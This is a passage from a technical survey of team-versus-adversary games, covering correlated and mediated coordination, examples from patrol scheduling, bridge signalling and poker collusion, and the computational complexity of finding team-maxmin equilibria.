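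The true worst-case ratio is at least 4/3. In one example, d defenders guard a row of d+1 targets, and each can cover either of two neighbouring targets. If they share a random draw, they can leave one random target open, so each target is covered with probability 1−1/(d+1), which approaches 1 as the row grows. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the defenders randomise independently, some target is always covered with probability less than 3/4.

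*Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) considers agents who travel between two points while interceptors add tolls to some roads. Suppose there are m separate routes, and the team pays once for each route it uses, however many agents take it. Agents who share a random draw all take the same route. Agents who randomize independently spread out, and when tolls are high, their best plan multiplies the team's cost by the average number of different routes they use, which is about 6.5 for ten agents and ten routes.

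In general, Orzech and Rinard prove that the ratio grows no faster than the number of agents or the number of roads an interceptor would have to close to cut the network in two, whichever is smaller. They attribute the mild loss to a limit on interceptors, who can make a road worse to travel but can't close it, so the team never loses everything by failing to coordinate.

### What random games can show

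Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation on games from GAMUT, a program that generates test games. They gave every teammate the first player's payoffs, kept all payoffs between 0 and 1, and generated 100 games of each size, with up to 150 actions in three-player games, 50 in four-player games and 30 in five-player games. They computed the correlated value exactly with linear programming. They estimated the independent value by running a global optimisation program for up to an hour per game and taking the best strategies it found. Better strategies may exist, so the reported ratios are, if anything, too high.

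With three players, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, whereas the worst case for 150 actions is 150. The ratio rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with five. The procedure for turning correlated strategies into independent ones also did much better than its guarantee. On average it gave the team more than 80% of the optimiser's payoff with three players, and more than 60% at every size.

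Much of this follows from how random games work. Suppose every payoff is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, and two teammates and an adversary have 150 actions each. If the teammates pick at random, their payoff against any adversary action is the average of 22,500 draws, which is very close to 1/2. If the adversary picks at random, each joint action gives the average of 150 draws, and even the best of the 22,500 joint actions averages only about 0.6. So the ratio can't be much more than 1.2, and it approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. Coordination helps little here because no outcome depends on it. In the matching game, almost every outcome gives 0 and the few good ones require agreement, a pattern that independent draws almost never produce.

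Basilico and colleagues found a hint of this in their own tests of four families of more structured three-player games, using 20 games of each size. Three of the families behaved like the random games. In the fourth, Bertrand oligopoly, where firms compete by setting prices, the ratio appeared to keep growing with the number of actions.

Celli and Gatti ran a similar experiment on random games played in steps, with two actions at every decision and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For three players and 2,048 possible endings, the worst-case loss was a factor above 45, but the average they measured was below 2. These figures compare teams that can exchange messages during play with teams that can only agree on a plan beforehand, so they don't measure the price of uncorrelation. The loss grew as players saw less of what had happened before their turn, so Celli and Gatti suggested that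 it may be greatest when everyone moves at once. Their payoffs were also random, so the small averages have the same limitation.

### Two against one at poker

In *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, An and Černý (2020) measured the loss from not coordinating in Kuhn poker, a small version of poker in which each player pays one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip in a single round. Two players teamed up against a third, with decks of 8 to 12 cards. With 12 cards, the team lost an average of 0.055 chips per hand when its members randomised independently and 0.014 when they drew a joint plan at random before the deal. Across the five decks, the joint plan cut the loss by 59% to 77%. They credit *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues,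 with finding large losses from independent play with smaller decks.

These percentages make coordination look much more important than the price of uncorrelation would. The team's payoff ranges from −4 to 2 chips. The two results for 12 cards are about 0.658 and 0.664 when that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1.01. Both figures are correct, but the percentage is large mainly because the game is nearly even, so the team's loss is small to begin with.

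A more serious problem with the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues only approximated the independent strategies. Their algorithm allowed an error of 1% of the payoff range, or 0.06 chips, and the gap between the two kinds of team was smaller than this for every deck. Independent teammates may therefore do better than the reported figures suggest.

### Patrol boats that don't coordinate

Jiang and colleagues also look at targets of unequal value, where the loss has no upper limit. In the example of three targets in a row, suppose the attacker values the middle target so highly that the defenders must cover it almost all the time. With a shared draw, the defenders take turns in the middle and whoever is free covers an outer target, so each outer target is covered half the time. Without one, a single defender has to stay in the middle permanently. The other can cover only one outer target,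 and the attacker chooses the open one. If an attack on a covered outer target is worth x to the defenders and an attack on an open one is worth 1, they get (1+x)/2 with a shared draw and 1 without. The ratio can exceed 2 because the attacker and the defenders value the targets differently, so the game is not zero-sum.

All of this assumes that the defenders at least choose their probabilities together. Jiang and colleagues also consider defenders who commit one after another, each planning as if nobody will come later. Suppose there are two groups of k equally valuable targets and two boats, each able to cover either all of its own group or any one target in the other. If each boat covers its own group, every target is protected. But a boat that plans alone chooses each of its k+1 options with equal probability, and so does the next, so each target is covered at most 2/(k+1) of the time.

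In a more realistic setting, Jiang and colleagues simulated two patrol boats on a map of the port of Boston, with real travel times, a limit on patrol length and 100 random draws of the targets' values. When the values were broadly similar, defenders who chose their probabilities together lost almost nothing, with an average ratio of at most 1.038. Committing one after another in the worse order raised it to as much as 1.749. When some targets were far more attractive to the attacker than others, the two figures reached 1.434 and 3.347, or losses of about 30% and 70%. The uneven values were modelled on the paper's own worst-case example, so the higher figures show possible losses rather than typical ones.

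In both settings the loss was greatest for patrols of medium length. Boats on short patrols rarely reach the same targets, so they have little to coordinate. On long patrols, a coordinated pair already protects every target, so extra time helps only the uncoordinated pair.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that agencies should schedule their boats jointly, but doubt that organisations as independent as the Coast Guard and the New York police would agree to it. Cooperation is also hard to arrange in theory when defenders' preferences differ. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) found that no coordination scheme can meet all of a small set of basic requirements, including that defenders report their preferences truthfully and follow its recommended strategies.

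## What do agreements before play and messages during play add?

Teammates in a game played in steps can share randomness, which makes them hard to predict, and information, which helps them choose well. They can arrange the randomness before play starts, but they can share an observation only after making it.

Celli and Gatti define an equilibrium for each case. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation* (TMECor), the teammates agree on a probability distribution over joint plans, and a *correlation device*, such as a coin, picks one plan just before play. Each teammate learns their part of the plan and follows it without sending messages. The distribution maximises the team's guaranteed payoff, and the adversary's strategy is a best response that leaves the team no way to gain by changing its distribution. Teammates can still learn from each other's public moves. Cacciamani, Celli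 and colleagues (2021) also allow this in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, but forbid all other communication during play.

In a *team-maxmin equilibrium with communication* (TMECom), a mediator works for the team throughout the game. Whenever it is a teammate's turn, they tell the mediator which information set they are in, and the mediator privately recommends an action. The recommendation can be random and can depend on all earlier reports and recommendations. Teammates with a private channel could do without a separate mediator by telling each other everything they see and applying a rule they agreed on beforehand.

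### Why teammates have no reason to lie

Mediators have a harder job when the players want different things. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which each player privately reports what they know and the mediator privately recommends an action to each of them, following a rule fixed in advance. A player might lie to get a better recommendation, or ignore the recommendation. Someone selling a faulty car, for example, would not admit the fault to a mediator who would use it to set the price. The mediator therefore needs a rule under which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium. These requirements, which economists call *incentive constraints*, can rule out outcomes that everyone would prefer.

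Celli and Gatti point out that a team needs no such constraints, because its members have the same payoff. Suppose the mediator uses the rule with the highest guarantee and the adversary plays the matching equilibrium strategy. The minimax theorem applies because the mediator can randomise over complete rules, so no other rule does better against this adversary. Suppose also that a teammate could gain by misreporting an observation. The mediator could get the same result by switching to a rule that treats the true observation as if it were the reported one. This would raise the whole team's payoff, which contradicts the fact that no other rule does better. The same reasoning covers a teammate who wants to ignore a recommendation.

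The argument fails if the mediator uses a poor rule, because a teammate may then have a good reason to disobey. It also requires teammates to have identical payoffs, or at least to rank every lottery over outcomes the same way.

### What each form of coordination is worth

A team with a mediator does at least as well as a team with only a plan, which does at least as well as a team whose members randomise independently. Celli and Gatti write this as

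$$v_{\text{Com}}\;\ge\;v_{\text{Cor}}\;\ge\;v_{\text{No}},$$

where the three values belong to the TMECom, the TMECor and the TME. Both inequalities hold because the better-equipped team can always imitate the other. If each teammate would draw their own plan separately, a correlation device can make the same separate draws for them. If a correlation device would draw a joint plan, a mediator can draw it too, keep it, and recommend its actions one at a time while ignoring everything the teammates report. The adversary's options are the same in all three cases, so a larger set of team strategies can't lower the best guarantee. In a game of perfect information, where every player sees every move, the three values are equal.

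A mediator's ability to flip new coins during play gives a team no extra advantage. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) considers teams that receive a shared random seed at every step, and notes that they can instead draw a full set of strategies at random before the game. This plan can include the result of every future coin flip and what to do after each. A mediator therefore adds only the teammates' observations to such a plan.

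In the matching game with a spy, agreeing on a plan before play leaves the team's value at 1/2, because the spy has no choices to plan. During play, a mediator who passes on what the spy sees raises the value to 1.

Celli and Gatti use larger versions of this game to find how large the losses can get. The adversary now has m actions, and the team scores 1 only if every teammate except the spy picks the adversary's action. The size of a game is L, the number of final positions in its tree. The following ratios use the worst number of players and actions for each comparison.

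| Values compared | Ratio in the worst example | With 1,024 final positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator and independent play | L/2 | 512 |
| Plan drawn before play and independent play | L/4 | 256 |
| Mediator and plan drawn before play | √L | 32 |

The second row uses the ordinary matching game, without a spy. The ratios come from examples, so the worst case is at least this bad, and other games could be worse. The first two ratios need large teams with two actions per player, because every extra teammate is another person who has to guess right. The third is largest for a team of two, the spy and one teammate. The teammate has nobody to synchronise with, so the entire loss comes from not hearing what the spy saw.

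### A message that the adversary can read

The spy can't send a message without a mediator. In many games a teammate's ordinary moves are visible to everyone, and the team can use them as messages if it can keep the adversary from understanding them. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a small signalling game:

1. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and shows it only to the first teammate.
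2. The first teammate announces 0 or 1 to everybody. The announcement may be true or false.
3. The second teammate and the adversary each guess the bit.

The team wins 1 if the second teammate is right and the adversary is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

If the teammates randomise independently, an honest announcement is useless, because the adversary hears it too and also guesses correctly. A vaguer announcement doesn't help. Let r be the probability that the bit is 1 after a particular announcement, and q the probability that the second teammate then guesses 1. The team wins with probability rq if the adversary guesses 0, and (1−r)(1−q) if the adversary guesses 1. The adversary knows both r and q and picks the guess that is worse for the team. The second teammate does best by choosing q = 1−r, which makes both probabilities r(1−r). This is at most 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when r = 1/2, when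 the announcement reveals nothing. The team therefore wins at most a quarter of the time, and its value is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

The teammates can do better by secretly flipping a coin together before the game. If it lands heads, the first teammate announces the true bit and the second repeats it. If it lands tails, the first announces the opposite bit and the second reverses it. The second teammate is therefore always right. The bit the adversary hears is equally likely to be true or false, so the adversary learns nothing from it and guesses wrong half the time. This raises the team's value to 0. It can't rise further, even with a mediator, because an adversary who guesses at random is right half the time whatever the team does.

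Cryptographers call this trick the *one-time pad*. The teammates can use each coin flip only once. If they reused it in a second round, an adversary who had seen the first bit by then could compare it with the first announcement and learn whether the team was lying.

If the first teammate can't make an announcement, a coin flip before play doesn't help because there is no announcement to disguise, and only a mediator can bring the value back to 0. The games so far compare as follows.

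| Game | Independent play (TME) | Plan drawn before play (TMECor) | Mediator during play (TMECom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Matching game with a spy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Signalling game | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling game, no announcement | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

### The team as one forgetful player

Carminati and colleagues replace the team with a *coordinator*, an imagined player who makes every teammate's decisions. The tree, chance moves and information sets stay the same, but the coordinator owns all the teammates' information sets and receives the sum of their payoffs. In the signalling game, the coordinator sees the bit when choosing the announcement. When guessing, the coordinator remembers the announcement but has forgotten the bit, because the second teammate never saw it.

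The team's strategies then turn into standard types of strategy for the coordinator:

- A joint plan is a *pure strategy*, which fixes one action at every information set.
- A correlated strategy is a *mixed strategy*. The coordinator draws a pure strategy at random before play and sticks to it.
- Independent strategies form a *behavioural strategy*. The coordinator makes a new random choice at each information set, unconnected to the others.

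By Kuhn's theorem, the last two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. Such a player can imitate a mixed strategy by picking each action, at each information set, with the probability that the mixed strategy would have picked it, given what they remember seeing and doing. The coordinator can't do this, because the choice may depend on something the coordinator has forgotten.

In the matching game, for example, the best mixed strategy is to choose heads for both teammates half the time and tails for both the other half. When choosing for the second teammate, the coordinator has forgotten the choice for the first, so a behavioural strategy picks heads with a fixed probability for each, p for the first and q for the second. It avoids heads followed by tails only if p(1−q) is 0, which means that p is 0 or q is 1. If p is 0, the teammates never both play heads, and if q is 1, they never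 both play tails.

A coordinator can imitate players who randomize separately by making all their random choices before play and writing them down. The exception is when a player can reach the same information set twice in one game, like a driver who can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. This never happens in a team whose members each have perfect recall.

A TMECor is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies of the coordinator's game. The coordinator can change several teammates' actions at once, so in a TMECor the teammates can't gain even by switching together, though they sometimes can in a TME.

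The coordinator can forget two kinds of information. In the matching game, the coordinator forgets only their own moves, and a plan made in advance makes up for that, because anyone who knows the plan knows what they did. In the signalling game, the coordinator forgets a fact about the world, which no plan can contain. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that in games of the first kind, such as the bidding card game Goofspiel, the team can work out its strategy as if each teammate saw everything the others saw, and still reach a TMECor. A mediator does not increase the team's payoff in such games. In general, a mediator receives every observation and remembers every recommendation, which gives the coordinator perfect recall and makes the TMECom the easiest of the three equilibria to compute.

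We can also translate any two-player zero-sum game with forgetful players into a team game by giving each information set to a different person. Each person makes a decision at only one information set, so they have nothing to forget. If the people who replace a player split that player's payoff equally, the team's coordinator faces exactly the original game. Results about forgetful players, including those on how hard their games are to solve, therefore hold for teams, and vice versa. This is useful because researchers also study forgetful players for other reasons, such as shrinking a large game by making its players forget unimportant details.

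### What the adversary knows

The TMECor assumes that the adversary knows the team's distribution over plans but not which plan the team has drawn. Assuming that the adversary knows the distribution is cautious, because if it knows less, the team's guarantee still holds and the team may do better. The secrecy of the draw matters much more, because a draw that the adversary can see does not help the team, as Brice and colleagues showed for games with a single move.

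A random draw that the team wrongly believes is secret can be worse than no draw. Suppose that in the signalling game the adversary has probability λ of finding out how the coin landed, and the teammates don't realise. When the adversary knows, it decodes the announcement and the team loses. Otherwise the team wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is (1−λ)/2. If λ is above 1/2, this is less than the 1/4 that teammates can guarantee without a coin, so a team that suspects a leak that large should stop using the code.

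*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies two cases of partial secrecy in games repeated many times. In one, a player's source of randomness partly leaks to the opponent. In the other, teammates have no shared source of randomness, but the adversary sees their past moves imperfectly, so they can use those moves as a limited secret source. In repeated games where everyone sees and remembers every move, past play provides no secret randomness to players trying to punish another player.

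### Bridge

Partners in bridge are a standard example of a team that plans before play and is silent afterwards. After an auction, one player, the declarer, tries to take a certain number of tricks, while the declarer's partner, the dummy, lays their cards face up. The two defenders can't see each other's hands, so they signal through the cards they play, for instance by playing a high card to encourage their partner to lead that suit.

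In the laws of bridge published by the Polish federation, PZBS, Law 73 (*Communication, Tempo and Deception*) allows partners to communicate only through their calls in the auction and the cards they play, which fits the TMECor well. Law 40 (*Partnership Understandings*) also requires each partnership to make its agreements available to its opponents. This fits the assumption that the adversary knows the team's distribution.

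Unlike the theory, bridge doesn't let partners use a secret shared draw. Law 40 requires the information that partners convey through their agreements to come from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal, which rules out a coin that the defenders flipped in secret before play. A player may still depart from the partnership's announced methods if their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it, so defenders may randomise independently but not jointly.

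Defenders can get their secret coin from the cards. A contributor to the forum thread *What's the problem with encrypted signals?* (2014) gives a sample agreement, in which the defender with an odd number of hearts uses one signalling code and the other defender uses the reverse. Suppose the defenders have found out how many hearts the declarer started with. They can see the dummy's hearts, and there are 13 in the pack, so each defender can work out how many their partner was dealt. If the two of them started with an odd total, exactly one of them had an odd number, and both know which one. The declarer knows the total but not the split, and so can't tell which defender is using which code. This is almost exactly the signalling game, with the split of the hearts as the coin. The defenders can show the declarer their agreement without revealing who is using which code.

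Winkler's *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence* describes signals of this kind and extends the idea to bidding, including ways to show a partner strength while hiding it from opponents. Tournament organisers have mostly banned the signals. The English Bridge Union's *Blue Book* (2024), a handbook for tournament players, bans any lead, signal or discard whose meaning depends in principle on information the declarer doesn't have. It makes an exception for one common position, in which the dummy has a long suit without the ace and the defender with the ace signals differently from their partner. The World Bridge Federation's systems policy, WBF (2023), bans signals that the declarer can't read because only the defenders have the key. In the bidding, the *Blue Book* permits any agreement from the opener's partner's first call onwards, which seems to leave room for Winkler's bidding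 methods.

Another contributor to the forum thread objects that the ban makes no sense, because an ordinary signal often tells the defenders more than it tells the declarer. The objection has some merit, since a defender always interprets a signal with the help of cards that the declarer can't see. The rule therefore has to distinguish codes that rely on hidden information from codes that merely benefit from it.

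The actual rules of bridge remove some of the team's strategies, so the TMECor overstates what honest defenders can guarantee. The TME may overstate it too, because a code based on the hearts needs no randomness from outside the deal, and independent teammates could use it.

Defenders who cheat move in the other direction, towards the TMECom. In a commentary on the 2017 laws, NZ Bridge recalls the 2015 discovery that some world-class players appeared to have regularly exchanged illicit information. The laws treat such prearranged communication as the gravest possible offence.

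### Collusion in poker

Two poker players who collude against a third fit the TMECor better. Cacciamani and colleagues assume that the colluders will split their winnings afterwards, so they have the same payoff, and that they don't want anyone to notice, so they can't send messages during the game. They don't have to disclose their agreements, and they can pick a secret plan at random before each hand.

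Carminati and colleagues imagine a coordinator who hears every bet but sees nobody's private cards. The coordinator therefore gives each colluder an instruction for every card they might hold, such as "raise with a king, otherwise fold". If the player then raises, the coordinator knows that they have the king. The colluders can do without the coordinator by drawing all the instructions at once before the deal and memorising them. A partner who knows the plan can then read a bet more accurately than the victim, who knows at most how often the colluders use each plan. The same coordinator is the starting point for rewriting a team as a single player who forgets nothing.

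A real victim usually doesn't know that the other two players are a team. The TMECor value is therefore the least the colluders can expect, and they could win more by exploiting a victim who plays as if everyone were independent. However, a strategy designed to exploit an unsuspecting player can do badly once that player realizes the others are colluding. Colluders who send each other their cards by phone would have the equivalent of a mediator, but with a greater risk that somebody notices.

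## How hard is it to compute a team's best strategy?

A team that agrees on a plan before play could find its best correlated strategy by linear programming over all its joint plans, but there are usually far too many to list. A practical algorithm has to avoid listing them and run in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Whether such an algorithm exists depends on how the teammates coordinate and whom they play against.

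### Easy to check, hard to solve

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions. Here the question is whether the team can guarantee a payoff of at least v. The class *NP* contains every question for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The best-known example is *satisfiability*, the question of whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but a computer can check one quickly.

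A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as satisfiability, is *NP-complete*. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

Games between two teams need two larger classes:

- Δ₂ᵖ contains the questions a computer could answer in polynomial time with an imaginary assistant who answers any NP question instantly. The computer can ask many questions and choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
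- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an X that works against every Y?", where checking one X against one Y is easy. For example, can you set half the variables of a formula so that it is true however an opponent sets the rest? Seeing your X doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to consider every Y.

NP lies inside Δ₂ᵖ, which lies inside Σ₂ᵖ, and most researchers believe that all three are different.

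| Team's coordination | Against one adversary | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator during play (TMECom) | polynomial time | polynomial time if both teams have a mediator |
| Plan drawn before play (TMECor) | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Independent play (TME) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Celli and Gatti proved the result for a mediator against one adversary. Carminati and colleagues proved the Δ₂ᵖ and Σ₂ᵖ results and credit the two NP-complete entries to Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo. Their results cover games in which players always know how many moves have been made.

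The entries for independent play allow a tiny error because exact values are harder to handle. When the matching game pays 2 for tails, its value is 6−4√2. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) replace the 2 with any larger whole number and get a value that contains that number's square root. A game in which chance picks among several such games can then encode a sum of square roots. Comparing the exact TME value with a threshold is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given whole number. Deciding this is difficult because the sum can be extremely close to the whole number, and in 2020 nobody had shown that the sum problem was in NP.

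### A game that asks for a satisfying assignment

The NP-hardness of the middle row comes from what teammates can't tell each other. Celli and Gatti use a construction by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges. It starts from a formula made of *clauses*, such as "x or not y", all of which have to be true. The game has three steps:

1. Chance picks a clause, each with equal probability.
2. The first teammate sees the clause and names one of its variables.
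3. The second teammate sees only the named variable and declares it true or false.

The team wins 1 if the declared value makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

The second teammate can't see the clause, so their plan must give each variable the same value for every clause, which makes it a truth assignment. The first teammate's best plan is to name a variable whose assigned value makes the clause true, if there is one. So the team can guarantee a win if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

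Every assignment to x and y fails exactly one of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", so the team wins at most 3/4 of the time. In general, if a formula with m clauses is unsatisfiable, the team wins at most 1−1/m of the time.

The argument still works if an adversary replaces chance in the first step. If the formula is satisfiable, a single fixed plan always wins, and if it isn't, an adversary who picks a clause at random keeps the team's expected payoff below 1. The team needs no randomness to win, so the argument covers the TME as well as the TMECor. With 100 clauses of three variables each and 30 variables in all, the game tree has only 600 endings, but the team has more than 10⁵⁶ joint plans.

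A mediator removes the difficulty by telling the second teammate which clause came up. The second teammate can then call x true for "x or y" and false for "not x or not y", so the team wins every time, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

Celli and Gatti turn this into an algorithm. They keep the tree and split the teammates' information sets, so that the teammate who moves knows what the others saw and did on their earlier turns. The team becomes one player with perfect recall, and the sequence form gives a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In their tests, the algorithm solved games with more than 16,000 endings within an hour.

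### Why a second team makes it harder

Against a single adversary, if a team can guarantee v, there is a short proof that it can. For the TMECor, the proof is a list of joint plans and their probabilities. Celli and Gatti show that the list can be short, because some optimal strategy uses no more plans than the adversary has sequences of actions. For the TME, the proof consists of each teammate's probabilities, rounded to enough digits. The checker then computes the adversary's best response, which is easy because the adversary has perfect recall.

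If the opponent is also a team, checking a strategy requires finding that team's best response, which is NP-hard, as the satisfiability game shows. When teammates play independently, the question becomes whether some strategy achieves the target payoff against every joint plan of the other team, and questions of this form define the class Σ₂ᵖ.

A correlated strategy is easier to find because the team's average payoff is linear in the probabilities of its plans. An algorithm can propose a strategy and ask the imaginary assistant for the most damaging reply. If that reply pushes the team's average payoff below v, it also rules out a region of other strategies. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique, needs only polynomially many such rounds to find a strategy that guarantees at least v or show that there is none, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ.

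Carminati and colleagues prove that independent play is this hard using a game between two teams of three. Chance assigns each player a variable from their own team's half of a formula, and the player chooses its value. Teammates who give the same variable different values receive a huge penalty, so each team has to follow one consistent assignment. The first team scores when the six chosen values make some part of the formula true. Computing the best payoff the first team can guarantee therefore settles whether it can set its variables so that the formula is true whatever the other team does.

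The Δ₂ᵖ proof uses a similar game in which both teams try to name the satisfying assignment that comes last in alphabetical order. Both results hold even without chance moves. In the Δ₂ᵖ game, for example, one extra player on each side can secretly pick a number, and the remainder when their sum is divided by the number of variables determines which variable comes up. Either player can make every variable equally likely by picking uniformly at random.

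### How close can an approximation get?

In games where all players move once, at the same time, the input lists every joint action of the team, so linear programming can find the TMECor in polynomial time. Finding the TME is still hard in these games.

Suppose two teammates and an adversary have n actions each and every payoff is 0 or 1. Borgs and colleagues proved that computing the team-maxmin value to within 3/n² is NP-hard. With 100 actions, 3/n² is 0.0003, an error few people would care about. Hansen and colleagues strengthened the result by giving each player many identical copies of every action. The copies leave the value unchanged but increase n, so the same error becomes large compared with 1/n². With enough copies, computing the value to within 1/n^ε is NP-hard for any fixed positive ε. A program could easily find and delete the copies, so the result is weaker evidence that large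 natural games are hard than the formula suggests.

Hansen and colleagues also give an approximation algorithm, which relies on a theorem of Richard Lipton and Neal Young. In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a player with n actions can come within ε of the game's value by choosing uniformly at random from a list of about ln n/(2ε²) actions, with repeats allowed. Starting from a team-maxmin profile, we can replace the first teammate's strategy with such a list while keeping the second's fixed, then do the same for the second. Each replacement lowers the team's guaranteed payoff by at most ε, so some pair of short lists is nearly optimal, and a computer can find one by trying every pair.

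The running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n/ε². This is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It is still impractical, since Basilico and colleagues calculate that for two teammates with ten actions each and an error of 0.1, the search has to try more than 2⁸⁷ combinations. Lists of a fixed length would make the search polynomial, but Hansen and colleagues show that the lists sometimes have to grow with log n. In 2008 they left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a fixed error, even one as large as 0.99.

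In games played in steps, finding a near-optimal reply can be hard even for a team that knows the adversary's strategy. In the satisfiability game with random clauses, the team's best response wins with probability equal to the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Approximating that fraction beyond a certain constant factor is NP-hard, so Celli and Gatti conclude that the best-response problem is *APX-hard*, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP.

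The limit falls as the game gets longer. Celli and Gatti attach a new copy of the satisfiability game to every winning ending, so the team has to win h rounds in a row. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than (7/8)^h of the best payoff, which is about 26% for ten rounds.

### Computing a TME anyway

Worst-case results don't rule out algorithms that work on many games of moderate size. Basilico and colleagues tested several algorithms on the same random games they used to measure the price of uncorrelation.

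The most reliable was BARON, the global optimisation program behind those measurements. It returns the best strategies it has found and an upper limit on what any strategies could achieve. With three players, it usually proved these strategies optimal in games with up to 15 actions each. With four or five players, it did so only at five actions each. For three players with 130 actions each, where the payoff table has more than two million entries, it still guaranteed at least 70% of the optimum. At 140 actions its upper limit became useless, and on larger games it ran out of memory.

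The search through short lists performed much worse. When Basilico and colleagues required any meaningful guarantee, it finished only for games with at most 20 actions for three players, or five actions for more players.

A third method, iterated linear programming, fixes the strategies of all teammates but one and uses linear programming to find the best strategy for that one. It tries this for each teammate, keeps the most helpful change and repeats. The team's guarantee never falls, but the method can get stuck at poor strategies, such as "always heads" in the matching game, so Basilico and colleagues restart it from many different strategies. The method handled every test game, including those too large for BARON, and came very close to BARON's results in three-player games.

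Random games are an easy test for these methods, as they were for the price of uncorrelation. In games based on the Traveller's Dilemma, BARON's upper and lower bounds were far apart.

All these methods need the full payoff table. In some security games, one player's actions are too numerous to list. If an attacker can travel between any two of 20 points, there are more than a hundred trillion routes from one point to another. For two-player games, the usual method is to start with a few actions for each player, solve that small game, add any action from the full game that would be a better response, and repeat until no such action remains.

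Zhang and An (2020) show in *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games* that this method can fail badly for a team. Suppose the matching game starts with heads as everyone's only action. The adversary adds tails, and the team's score drops to 0. The method then stops, because this is the Nash equilibrium worth 0.

In their corrected version, the algorithm continues past that point and adds every joint action that would give the team more than the current value against some adversary action already in the small game. Zhang and An prove that this version always ends at a TME, and they give examples in which adding fewer joint actions fails. A faster variant first solves the correlated problem, which supplies a good starting set of actions. The correlated value is also an upper limit on the team-maxmin value, so the algorithm can stop as soon as its value reaches that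 limit.

The faster variant was tested on road grids in which two police officers each block one road and an adversary chooses a route. With an allowed error of 0.05, it took an average of 57 seconds on grids with 100 junctions. A method that lists every action ran out of memory on some of the test grids. Stopping at the first Nash equilibrium left the team between 26% and 56% worse off, and converting a correlated strategy into independent ones left it between 38% and 87% worse off. That conversion had appeared to work much better on random games, although the payoffs there were on a different scale.

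### Families of games that are easier

The problem is easier when the adversary has few actions. Hansen and colleagues show that if the adversary has only r actions in a one-move game, some team-maxmin profile uses at most r actions of each teammate. A computer can try every such selection and solve the small game that remains. With two teammates who have 100 actions each, there are about 25 million small games when r = 2 and about 26 billion when r = 3. The time is polynomial for any fixed r, but Hansen and colleagues give evidence that the exponent must grow with r for any algorithm.

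Other families limit what the team's coordinator forgets. Under *A-loss recall*, the coordinator may forget which action they chose at an earlier information set but remembers reaching it. The matching game satisfies this condition, but the satisfiability game doesn't because the coordinator forgets which clause the first teammate saw.

*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) reviews how A-loss recall makes computation easier. When a team has A-loss recall, polynomial-time algorithms can find both its best response and the optimal strategy of a perfect-recall adversary against it. By the minimax theorem, the adversary's optimal strategy gives the TMECor value. Computing the TME remains NP-hard, so removing the private information simplifies computation far more for a team that shares a plan than for one whose members randomise separately.

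Gimbert and colleagues extend this family by changing the order of moves. Suppose chance rolls a die, Alice learns something about the result, Bob learns nothing, and each then picks heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. If Alice moves first, the coordinator has to forget what she saw before choosing for Bob. If Bob moves first, the coordinator forgets only Bob's choice, and the game has A-loss recall. The order doesn't affect the payoffs, because the probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. An algorithm can test for such a reordering in time proportional to the size of the tree. A more general method converts any team game whose players have perfect recall into an A-loss game, but the new game can be exponentially larger.

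Carminati and colleagues also cite polynomial-time results for *triangle-free* games. These games restrict which information sets of two players can occur in the same play.

Gimbert and colleagues (2020), motivated by bridge bidding, show that a team can quickly find its best joint plan against a known opponent when chance has few possible outcomes. With K outcomes and a game tree of n positions, the time grows like n^K. This makes the method impractical for bridge with a full pack, which allows about 5×10²⁸ deals.

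In their simplified model of the auction, each player holds a private hand and either passes or bids a number higher than the last bid. The final bidder's team wins that number if the bidder can fulfil the bid, and loses it otherwise. Partners can also use bids as signals. In one example, South can fulfil a bid of at most 2 but bids 3 to show North a good hand, and North then bids 4.

To find a faster algorithm, Gimbert and colleagues require every player to pass after their first turn, which rules out North's second bid. They state that the best strategies of this kind can be computed in time proportional to the number of deals times the fourth power of the number of possible bids. But their argument appears to undercount the strategies. A strategy has to fix a bid for every hand a player might hold, so with two possible hands and six possible bids, North has 36 opening plans, whereas their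 formula gives 12. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of hands, so the stated running time doesn't follow from the argument.

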